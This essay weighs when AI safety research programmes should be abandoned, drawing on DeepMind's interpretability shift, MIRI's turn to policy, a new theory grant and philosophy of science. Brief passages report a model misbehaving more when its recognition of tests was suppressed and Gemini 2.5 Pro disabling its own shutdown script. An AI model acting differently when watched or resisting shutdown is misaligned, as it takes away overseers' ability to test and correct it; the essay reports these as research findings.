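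This argument is sound if the failures are independent. Suppose a great advance would lose a fair comparison 40% of the time, and a mediocre method 80% of the time. One loss doubles the odds that the method is mediocre, but four independent losses multiply them by 16. The actual results were not fully independent, because two members of the DeepMind team, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, had also worked on the study by Kantamneni and colleagues.

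The team kept SAEs as a tool for exploring models and data. SAEs had already helped it notice that its harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. Correcting this slightly favoured the probes, which might otherwise have learned the wrong pattern. The researchers turned to comparing models with one another and to studying both models deliberately trained to deceive and models that reason at length before answering. They said they might return to SAE research if they found an especially important and tractable direction, or if others made significant progress on its core problems, but they set no numerical threshold for either condition.

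Later evidence supports the decision. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on artificial data with known features. Three of four leading SAE designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features.

### The "pragmatic" turn

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, the same Google DeepMind team explained a larger change. The team would now choose problems that matter for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. It would measure progress on *proxy tasks*, tasks on today's models that stand in for a problem expected in later ones. It would also try the simplest methods first, including ones that don't look inside the model.

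One reason was that the team regretted how it had spent much of 2024 working on SAEs. It had measured progress by how accurately an SAE with a given number of active features could reconstruct a network's activations. The scores improved, but the researchers didn't know what an improvement meant or how good a score they needed. After the first six months, they had learned little about their original question of whether SAEs could make any activation interpretable. Measuring reconstruction was not a severe test in Mayo's sense, because an SAE can score well with the wrong features.

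The team also listed obstacles to full reverse-engineering. SAEs still left a significant reconstruction error that showed no sign of disappearing. Networks often compensate for ablations. The behaviour that now matters most involves long chains of reasoning and outside tools, which are much harder to trace than a single prediction.

Meanwhile, simpler methods were producing results. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests, its rate of misbehaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. The best direction for suppressing it came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not improve on it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. DeepMind's researchers read its written reasoning and found a conflict between finishing its task and allowing the shutdown. After they made clear in the prompt that shutdown took priority,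 the model always complied.

The team chose these examples to illustrate its approach, so they don't show how often the approach works. The team also acknowledges that it is hard to verify that an intervention has removed a model's awareness of being tested rather than disturbed the model in some other way. But each investigation answered a question that developers had about a real model, without needing a complete account of that model's computation.

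The expectation that AGI will arrive sooner played a smaller part. The team thinks AGI within two to five years is likely enough to make work that produces results in that period valuable. But it says it would want quick feedback even if AGI were 20 years away, and that the best argument for the new approach is that it seems to work.

The team kept many of its tools and skills and called ambitious reverse-engineering "one bet among several". It would welcome a complex method from singular learning theory that verifiably worked on an important task. Wiblin went further when introducing an interview with Nanda, calling the most ambitious vision "probably dead".

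The announcement mentions no stopping condition for the old programme, but it sets one for new projects. The team aims to find out within two weeks whether a research direction is promising, and advises extending an exploration at most once. This could end some good projects too early. Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic did the work on Sonnet 4.5, told DeepMind's researchers about a project in which people worked for a month or two without a clear goal before finding a direction associated with the model's usual assistant character. He thought the project might have produced nothing if they had started by looking for proxy tasks.

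### Gao's defence of full understanding

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, argued in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that the work should continue, describing this as his personal opinion. He says behaviour alone may not distinguish an honest model from a scheming one, and that knowing the mechanism could. He also thinks understanding is more likely to remain useful as models change, because researchers can't tell when a safety method will stop working if they don't know why it works.

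Gao agrees with DeepMind that researchers need frequent feedback from experiments, but he would measure something different. One of his tests replaces a feature's activations with those that its written explanation predicts. If the explanation is right, the model should perform as well as before. Another test removes everything outside a proposed circuit to see whether the behaviour remains.

Gao sees clear progress on circuits. A well-known circuit from 2022 used over 1,500 channels (more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each) to explain one simple behaviour. His team's newer circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, the team found them in models it had trained from scratch to be easier to interpret. Gao expects researchers can extend the methods to existing models, which would be a much better test.

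Every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest measures that Gao and his colleagues can devise. Gao takes this as a sign that the field has plenty of room to improve. But a measure on which everything scores zero can't distinguish good techniques from bad ones, so for now researchers have to use weaker measures. They could then repeat DeepMind's experience with SAEs and spend a year improving a number without knowing what it implies. DeepMind's remedy is to also judge ambitious work by its results on practical tasks.

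A commenter on Gao's post doubted that full understanding is possible even in principle, because no person could keep track of everything a large model knows. To answer even one question with certainty, a researcher would have to rule out hidden structure everywhere else in the network. The commenter saw little reason to call the research ambitious rather than pragmatic if it aims only to give better answers than other methods, but still wanted it to continue. Another commenter defended it, arguing that models may learn to evade simpler detection methods when developers train against those methods, and that a research direction can be promising if it might produce results in ten years.

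In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader objected to planning research by expected payoff at all. The reader argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories before developing them, and that a ten-year limit might have discouraged them. The objection has some force, but the examples leave out the many curious people who followed an idea for decades and found nothing. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from modest steps.

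### MIRI gives up a research programme

In 2017, MIRI began looking for a new foundation for AI that would not depend on gradient descent and would be easier to align. It kept most of the work private. At the end of 2019, it reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, its executive director, Nate Soares, announced that the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus.

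Soares did not know whether to blame the slow progress on how MIRI had carried out the project, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. MIRI stopped partly because he thought alignment researchers were working to a deadline and that it was better to abandon slow work for something with a real chance of shaping the first AGI systems. The update mentions no threshold that MIRI had set in advance and no experiment that had contradicted the theory. A programme can be too slow to finish by a certain date even if its ideas are right.

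Many people at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope for the underlying theory. Some staff tried to rescue the project, some moved to other research and some left. MIRI kept supporting other mathematical work, including a framework by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel for reasoning when none of the available hypotheses is exactly true. Because so little of the main project was public, outsiders could not judge whether MIRI had stopped too early or too late.

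### From research to policy

MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan. In January 2024, its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced in the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that policy and communication would probably take priority over research. MIRI would seek an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans.

This happened because MIRI's leaders had become less hopeful that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, and more hopeful about governments. Some of them had found OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more impressive than they expected. They had also not expected politicians to take the danger so seriously. When Bourgon attended a US Senate forum in 2023, the majority leader opened it by asking the guests how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was. Bourgon still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but every other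 plan he knew of seemed even less likely to.

In a poll in late 2023, MIRI researchers' median estimate of the time until AGI was nine years and their average was 14.6, though one person estimated 52. Nine years is short only if the remaining problem is very hard, and MIRI's leaders thought the field had made little progress relative to what was needed. Their pessimism therefore depended as much on how difficult they thought alignment was as on when they expected AGI.

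A lack of money doesn't seem to have forced the change. MIRI (2024) reported at year-end that it had spent $5.4 million to $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023 and expected to have $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years.

The decision was controversial inside and outside MIRI. According to a footnote in the January announcement, one colleague disagreed, believing that research was still MIRI's main strength and that the institute should develop technical standards for regulators. One reader predicted that MIRI would have little political influence but would succeed in discouraging people from technical research.

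In January, MIRI had also promised to keep investing in a range of research. By June it was preparing to part ways with its Agent Foundations team, which studied the mathematics of agency. MIRI said the team's members would continue as independent researchers. One of them, Abram Demski (2024), in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, described the team as eliminated and wrote that he had been out of a job for over a month. A reader of MIRI's June 2024 newsletter pointed out a tension in the new strategy, since pausing AI development is meant to gain time for something and research like the team's was an obvious candidate.

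### A decision to expand

Resolution, which Timaeus's researchers helped to found, moved in the opposite direction. In July 2026 it announced a $160 million grant from the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving on Murfet's Alignment Forum page. According to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026), Coefficient's chief executive called the grant Coefficient's biggest yet for technical AI safety. It was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation.

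In its launch post, Resolution lists five areas of interest:

- scalable oversight, or ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves;
- learning theory, which includes singular learning theory, other theories of deep learning and computational mechanics;
- heuristic arguments about what models know and how likely they are to do rare things;
- game theory;
- "personas", or simple patterns underlying a model's behaviour.

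Singular learning theory is thus one topic within one of the five areas. It may have more influence than this suggests, since four of the seven named founders come from Timaeus. But Resolution plans to cover only some of the areas at first, depending on which research directors it can hire. Neither announcement specifies a budget share for the theory.

The founders' main argument for expanding is that AI systems can now help with research. Coding agents had improved rapidly since late 2025, and AI had recently disproved a mathematical conjecture by Paul Erdős. The founders also mention singular learning theory's successes, including Timaeus's work on models with billions of parameters, but give them less weight. They think theory is well suited to automation because proofs and experiments are two separate ways to catch mistakes. They admit that their proofs will concern simplified models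 and can't give complete confidence about real ones, and that automation may not work in time.

The grant's stated aims are to speed up progress towards greater confidence in alignment "or to find evidence and obstacles showing why alignment is hard". The second aim gives the founders a reason to publish bad news, and they chose to stay independent of the AI companies partly so that they could do so loudly. However, evidence that alignment is hard differs from evidence that a particular approach has failed. Singular learning theory could prove useless for alignment even if alignment is fairly easy. Neither announcement states what result would lead Resolution to drop the theory.

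The grant's published conditions concern growth. Resolution will receive $108 million as a base, and the other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs. It hopes to raise more from other sources once it has shown success with partly automated research, but it doesn't define success. The grant agreement may contain research milestones. If so, publishing them would let outsiders judge the results against a standard set in advance.

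### What did most of the work?

| Decision | What prompted it | Stopping condition in the announcements | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind reduces SAE research, 2025 | A failed prediction, similar failures elsewhere, and probes that worked better | A measure of success, but no rule for stopping | SAEs as a tool for exploration |
| DeepMind gives up full reverse-engineering as its goal, 2025 | Disappointing progress and useful results from simpler methods | None for the old programme; two-week limits for new projects | Many of the tools and skills |
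| MIRI drops its main research programme, 2020 | Slow progress relative to an expected deadline | None | Attempts to rescue it, and other mathematical research |
| MIRI puts policy first, 2024 | Less hope of a technical solution in time, more hope in governments | None | Some research, but not the Agent Foundations team |
| Resolution expands, 2026 | AI that can help with research, more funding, and short timelines | None; part of the money depends on hiring and compute | Singular learning theory, as one topic among many |

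A more attractive alternative contributed to four of the five decisions. The exception was MIRI, which stopped in 2020 before it had found one. A specific failed prediction was central only to the decision about SAEs, and even then the team might have continued if linear probes had not done the same job with so few resources.

We can judge how much timelines mattered by asking what each organisation would have done if it had been sure that AGI was 30 years away. DeepMind would probably still have reduced its SAE research, because the probes were already better. By its own account it would also have wanted quicker feedback, although it could more easily have made a bet like Gao's. MIRI would probably have given its 2017 programme longer, since its leaders still had some hope in the theory. Its move to policy would have made much less sense, because that decision rested on the belief that research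 could not succeed in time.

All these reasons come from the people who made the decisions, and people tend to remember their reasons as better organised than they were. Explaining such a decision publicly may also be unusual. A long-standing critic of mechanistic interpretability said that "most people pivot quietly" when thanking Nanda for writing about DeepMind's change.

Short timelines have also led organisations in different directions. DeepMind took them as a reason to concentrate on methods that work on current models, MIRI to seek a halt, and Resolution to put far more money into theory. They disagree mainly about what could still make a difference in the time available. MIRI doubted that any technical research would be fast enough, whereas Resolution is betting that AI can speed it up.

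## When should a programme be abandoned?

An organisation should stop working on a programme when its people could expect to achieve more elsewhere. This can happen long before anyone has refuted the programme's ideas. Philosophers of science have mostly asked whether the evidence alone can show that a programme is finished, which is a harder question, and they have not found a rule that everyone accepts.

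### Lakatos and Feyerabend

Lakatos divided a programme into a *hard core* of central claims, which its supporters refuse to give up, and a *protective belt* of further assumptions, which they change when a prediction fails. To predict a planet's position from Newton's laws, for example, an astronomer also has to assume which other bodies are pulling on it. If the planet turns up in the wrong place, she can keep the laws and look for another body. In mechanistic interpretability, the hard core is roughly that networks contain features and circuits that people can understand, and the belt includes the assumption that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find them. In singular learning theory, the hard core is that the geometry measured by λ governs what networks learn, and the belt includes assumptions about how gradient descent resembles Bayesian learning.

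Lakatos thought it could be rational to protect a programme's core for a very long time. If the earth goes round the sun, nearby stars should shift slightly against distant ones over the year. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, nobody detected the shift until 1838, almost three centuries after Copernicus published his theory. Earlier instruments were too crude to show it.

In his chapter of Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, Lakatos describes another long wait. In 1815, William Prout proposed that all atoms are built from hydrogen atoms, so every pure element should have a whole-number atomic weight. Chemists kept finding exceptions, such as chlorine at about 35.5, and in 1860 one chemist concluded that the theory had no foundation. About fifty years later, Ernest Rutherford's school realised that atoms with different masses can behave identically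 in chemical reactions. Natural chlorine is about three-quarters atoms of mass 35 and one-quarter mass 37, which gives an average of 35.5. Lakatos concludes that there was never a rational reason to eliminate Prout's programme.

Prout's case is weaker evidence for patience than it seems, because the solution came from a different line of research. Lakatos himself writes that Prout's followers never dreamt of separating atoms by physical means. Another fifty years of purifying chemicals would probably not have rescued the theory.

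Lakatos set no limit on how long a programme may go without progress. Paul Feyerabend, a philosopher and friend of his, objected that a standard without a time limit has no practical force, because an apparent decline may be the start of a long advance. He argued that adding a limit doesn't solve the problem, because supporters who are allowed to wait at all can ask, "why not wait a little longer?"

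Lakatos said he was offering a way to appraise programmes, not advice to scientists or their funders. He allowed supporters of a failing programme to carry on as long as they admitted its failures. Feyerabend thought this amounted to letting people do as they liked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares Lakatos's position to a police force that can call people criminals but never arrest them, and finds no developed reply to Feyerabend's objection in Lakatos's letters.

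Feyerabend's question is easier to answer because waiting has a downside. A funder can support only so many researchers, and each year they spend on one programme leaves less time for others.

### Working on an unlikely idea

Someone who abandons a programme may have rejected its claims or just stopped working on it. Laudan separated these decisions by distinguishing between accepting a theory and pursuing it, and he proposed a rule for pursuit. According to von Eckardt (1990), in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*, he held that it is rational to pursue a research tradition if it is solving problems faster than any of its rivals. Von Eckardt criticises this rule, paying particular attention to whether cognitive science was worth pursuing. *Rationally warranted promise* lists other proposed criteria, including how fertile an idea is in empirical work and whether its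 concepts are viable.

Laudan's rule would probably favour mechanistic interpretability over singular learning theory, because interpretability researchers solve many small problems each year. But the comparison depends on how finely one divides the problems. And if all researchers followed the rule, they would all work on the same programme.

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, argues that such uniformity can be bad for a field even if everyone judges the evidence correctly. He imagines eighteenth-century chemists choosing between the phlogiston theory of burning and Lavoisier's new chemistry. One experiment shifts the evidence from 51–49 in favour of phlogiston to 51–49 against it, and every chemist changes sides, so nobody is left to work on phlogiston even though it is still almost as well supported as its rival.

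Kitcher also gives a model in which N researchers choose between two methods, at most one of which can succeed. With n people working on it, a method succeeds with probability p(1 − e^(−kn)). Here p is its chance of success with unlimited effort, and k measures how quickly extra people help. The best number to assign to the more promising method is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k.

Suppose there are 100 researchers, k is 0.05, and the methods have chances of 60% and 10%. Then 68 people should work on the better method and 32 on the other, because a 69th person on the better method would add less than the 32nd person adds on the other. This split gives the field about a 66% chance of success, compared with 60% if everyone chooses the better method. But if there are about 35 researchers or fewer, they should all work on the better method.

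A small minority working on a method can also be too few to give it much chance of success. Kitcher considers methods whose chances improve little until a critical mass of people work on them. By his formula, if such a method needs 60 researchers to reach its full chance of success, 10 researchers give it only about 7% of that chance.

The numbers depend on the model. Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon, whose work is described in the University of Pennsylvania's *Division of Cognitive Labor*, found that slightly weakening two of the model's key assumptions changes its behaviour qualitatively. They were disputing the claim that competition for credit leads scientists to divide themselves up in the best way. *Some Remarks on the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2015) argues that institutions inside and outside science also influence the division, and that moving scientists from one method to another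 is difficult in practice. In AI alignment, a single large grant can change the division within weeks.

Kitcher thinks that a researcher who only wanted to believe the truth would work on the theory most likely to be true. Working on a less likely theory looks rational only when other people are working on the most likely one. So one organisation can be right to leave a programme while another is right to stay.

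### Is another year worth it?

Suppose a programme has a 10% chance of being sound, meaning that its approach can eventually produce a decisive result. If it is sound, it has a 30% chance of producing one each year, and if it isn't, it never will. A sound programme has a 0.7³ = 34.3% chance of going three years without a decisive result. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the programme is sound after three such years is

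(0.1 × 0.343) / (0.1 × 0.343 + 0.9) ≈ 3.7%.

Another year then offers a chance of success of 0.3 × 3.7%, or about 1.1%.

| Years without a decisive result | Chance that the programme is sound | Chance of success in the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 7.2% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 5.2% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 3.7% | 1.1% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 0.8% |

Whether 1.1% is enough depends on what else the researchers could do. If they could switch to work with a 2% chance each year of an equally valuable result, they should leave after two years. If success in the original programme would be twice as valuable as success in the other work, they should leave after four. In either case, they would be leaving without anyone having shown that the programme is unsound.

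Supporters may object that 30% a year is too optimistic for theoretical work. At 5% a year, three years without a result would lower the chance that the programme is sound only from 10% to 8.7%, but the chance of success in another year would be only about 0.4%. If good theory takes a long time, the lack of results is less worrying, but the case for working on the theory is also weaker if there is a deadline.

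Partial results can change the answer considerably. Suppose that among programmes with no decisive result after three years, 60% of the sound ones and 15% of the unsound ones have produced a confirmed novel prediction. Such a prediction then multiplies the odds that a programme is sound by four, raising the probability from 3.7% to about 13%. The chance of success in another year becomes about 4%, which is higher than at the start. Without such a prediction, the probability that the programme is sound falls to 1.8%, and the chance of success in another year is 0.5%.

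The benefit is much smaller if unsound programmes often produce similar results. If 40% of them did, the prediction would raise the chance of soundness only to 5.4% and the chance of success in the next year to 1.6%. A central question for singular learning theory is therefore how often a false theory would have produced something like the match between attention-head types and their LLC curves. Some partial results, such as a less biased reward model, also have some value whether or not the theory behind them is sound.

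These calculations are for a group choosing between two projects. Under Kitcher's model, a whole field should move researchers away from a less promising method more gradually. In the example with 100 researchers, if that method's chance of success falls from 10% to 3.7%, the number who should work on it falls from 32 to 22. The number reaches zero only when the chance falls to about 0.4%.

### How much time is left?

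A decisive result is useful only if it comes in time to be applied, and people disagree widely about how much time there is. DeepMind's interpretability team plans for the possibility of AGI within two to five years, while one researcher in MIRI's 2023 poll estimated 52 years. The table shows the chance that the programme above, after three unsuccessful years, produces a decisive result in time to be applied.

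| Years until people need the result | Usable at once | Takes 3 years to apply | Takes 20 years to apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 1.9% | 0% |
| 10 | 3.6% | 3.4% | 0% |
| 50 | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.7% |

Someone who is unsure which row is right should weigh all four by how likely they are, rather than pick a middle one. Work that takes 20 years to apply is worthless on either middle row, but if all four rows are equally likely, it has about a 0.9% chance of helping, because there might be 50 years left. Short timelines count heavily against slow research, but only someone certain of them could ignore it.

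AI may shorten the wait, which is the main reason Resolution's founders gave for expanding. If AI allows people to do four years' work in one, a sound programme would have a 76% chance of a decisive result in the next year, and this programme's chance of success would rise from 1.1% to 2.8%.

However, AI would probably speed up the alternative work too. With the same speed-up, its chance of success would rise from 2% to about 7.8%, whereas the original programme's can never exceed 3.7%, the chance that it is sound. Supporters therefore need to argue that AI will help theory more than it helps other safety research. They can point out that checking a formal proof takes little computing power, whereas an experiment on a large model may take a great deal. But AI may help least with questions that neither proofs nor experiments can settle, such as whether "feature" is the right concept. Faster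 AI research could also mean that people need an answer sooner.

Faster research would also reveal failure sooner. If the accelerated year passed without a decisive result, the chance that the programme was sound would drop to about 0.9%. Automation therefore supports a short, intensive test more than it supports decades of patience. It might also be a reason to wait, while a few people maintain the expertise, until the tools are good enough to run the test with few resources.

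### Steam engines and thermodynamics

In the 2025 talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Jesse Hoogland argues for theory mainly from a historical example. In 1817, a steamboat's boiler exploded at Norwich and killed ten people. A parliamentary committee recommended wrought iron instead of cast iron, safety valves, and pressure tests. On Hoogland's account, it also asked for research into how steam engines would behave at higher temperatures and pressures. Thermodynamics and the kinetic theory of gases followed two to five decades later. Hoogland compares safety valves to the guardrails on today's models, and pressure tests to developers' tests for dangerous capabilities. He expects AI to need a deeper theory as well, because developers can predict that larger models will perform better overall but not which abilities they will gain.

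The comparison with thermodynamics is a reasonable argument for patience. A funder who demanded a decisive result within three years would have given up on thermodynamics in the 1820s. A good theory can also apply to untested conditions, where safety engineers most need help.

But the same history supports people who want to do practical work first. Engineers could fit safety valves without waiting for thermodynamics. If a theory of deep learning takes as long as thermodynamics did, it belongs in the right-hand column of the table and will help only if there are decades left. Hoogland also chose a theory that we know succeeded, while many other theories failed.

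Engineers could learn from a steam boiler explosion and build a safer boiler. If a serious failure of powerful AI left no second chance, people would have more reason to want a theory beforehand, but that would not make the theory arrive any sooner. Interim safeguards would also become more important.

Supporters can reply that much of the theory already exists. Hoogland says that singular learning theory explained two decades ago how Bayesian learners generalise to new data of a familiar kind, under some conditions on the amount of data. That could shorten the wait for results. But it also means that the remaining work is largely application, so it is reasonable to expect results sooner than from a new branch of physics.

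### Four possible stopping rules

Feyerabend may be right that no rule works for every programme. An organisation can still choose a rule for one programme if it knows which mistakes the rule is likely to cause.

The easiest rule to apply is to abandon a programme when it misses a fixed date. Timaeus promised concrete safety improvements for frontier models by February 2026, so under this rule it would have stopped work on singular learning theory that month. But a late result can still be correct, and researchers can miss a date because they ran out of money or found a better project, as Timaeus did with parts of its 2024 proposal. For mechanistic interpretability, the obvious date is Anthropic's 2027 goal, but we would need a test for whether the goal had been met. Researchers will also promise less if missing a date means closure.

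Abandoning a programme when a core prediction fails would tie the decision more closely to the evidence. In singular learning theory, the best candidate for such a prediction is the 2023 conjecture that most of what people loosely called phase transitions in training were also Bayesian phase transitions. But like the four failure conditions in the same plan, the conjecture included no numbers, so nobody can say how many exceptions would refute it. In mechanistic interpretability, the failure of SAEs to recover one correct list of features would justify giving up the idea of such a list. It would not justify giving up the study of circuits, which researchers can do without SAEs.

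This rule would also end sound programmes whose instruments are poor. Astronomers would have had to reject Copernicus's theory because they couldn't see the stars shift as the Earth moved. Lakkapragada's low estimates of λ for polynomials would have counted against the theory instead of the estimator. Before abandoning a programme, researchers would need to check that their instrument could have detected the predicted effect.

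A third rule is to stop a line of work when it repeatedly loses to simpler methods. This rule would have worked well for SAEs used to detect harmful messages, but it could also have ended their use in looking for problems nobody has thought of. Singular learning theory would survive the rule, but only because patterning has rarely been compared with simpler methods. A funder could fix this by treating a missing comparison as a loss after a year or two. Even then, a loss would show only that a method wasn't worth using yet, not that the theory behind it was wrong.

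Outside reviewers can notice more easily than supporters when researchers have drifted from their original question to problems they created themselves. Lakatos saw this in the work of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who set out to show how facts can partly confirm scientific theories and, in Lakatos's view, ended up writing technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Carnap and his followers seemed to be making progress because they kept solving problems, but they had created many of those problems themselves. DeepMind's team came to a similar view of its own work on SAE reconstruction scores. A reviewer of singular learning theory could ask whether better ways of estimating λ are bringing anyone closer to a safer model.

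Reviewers can also misjudge a programme. In 1974 Peter Urbach, who worked closely with Lakatos, judged that attempts to explain group differences in IQ scores by environment were degenerating. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Flynn reversed the position thirteen years later when he discovered that scores had risen greatly between generations, which heredity could not explain. Singular learning theory is also hard to review because few people understand both its mathematics and large language models, and many of them have worked with Timaeus. Mechanistic interpretability has many more potential reviewers, but most have built their careers on it. Independent experiments, such as the UCLA study of Pythia-1B, are therefore likely to be more useful than a panel's opinion.

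The rules work better together. A fixed date could trigger a review instead of closing the programme, and the reviewers could examine the failed predictions and independent baseline comparisons. If a method repeatedly loses to a simpler one, a developer has enough reason not to rely on it, but a field with many researchers might still keep a few people working on the theory behind it.

A stopping rule should also include conditions for starting again, as DeepMind's decision about SAEs did. Prout's idea recovered because of discoveries its supporters had not been looking for, and the same could happen to either programme. If researchers publish their code and failed experiments when they stop, others can restart the work more easily, which makes stopping too early a less serious mistake.
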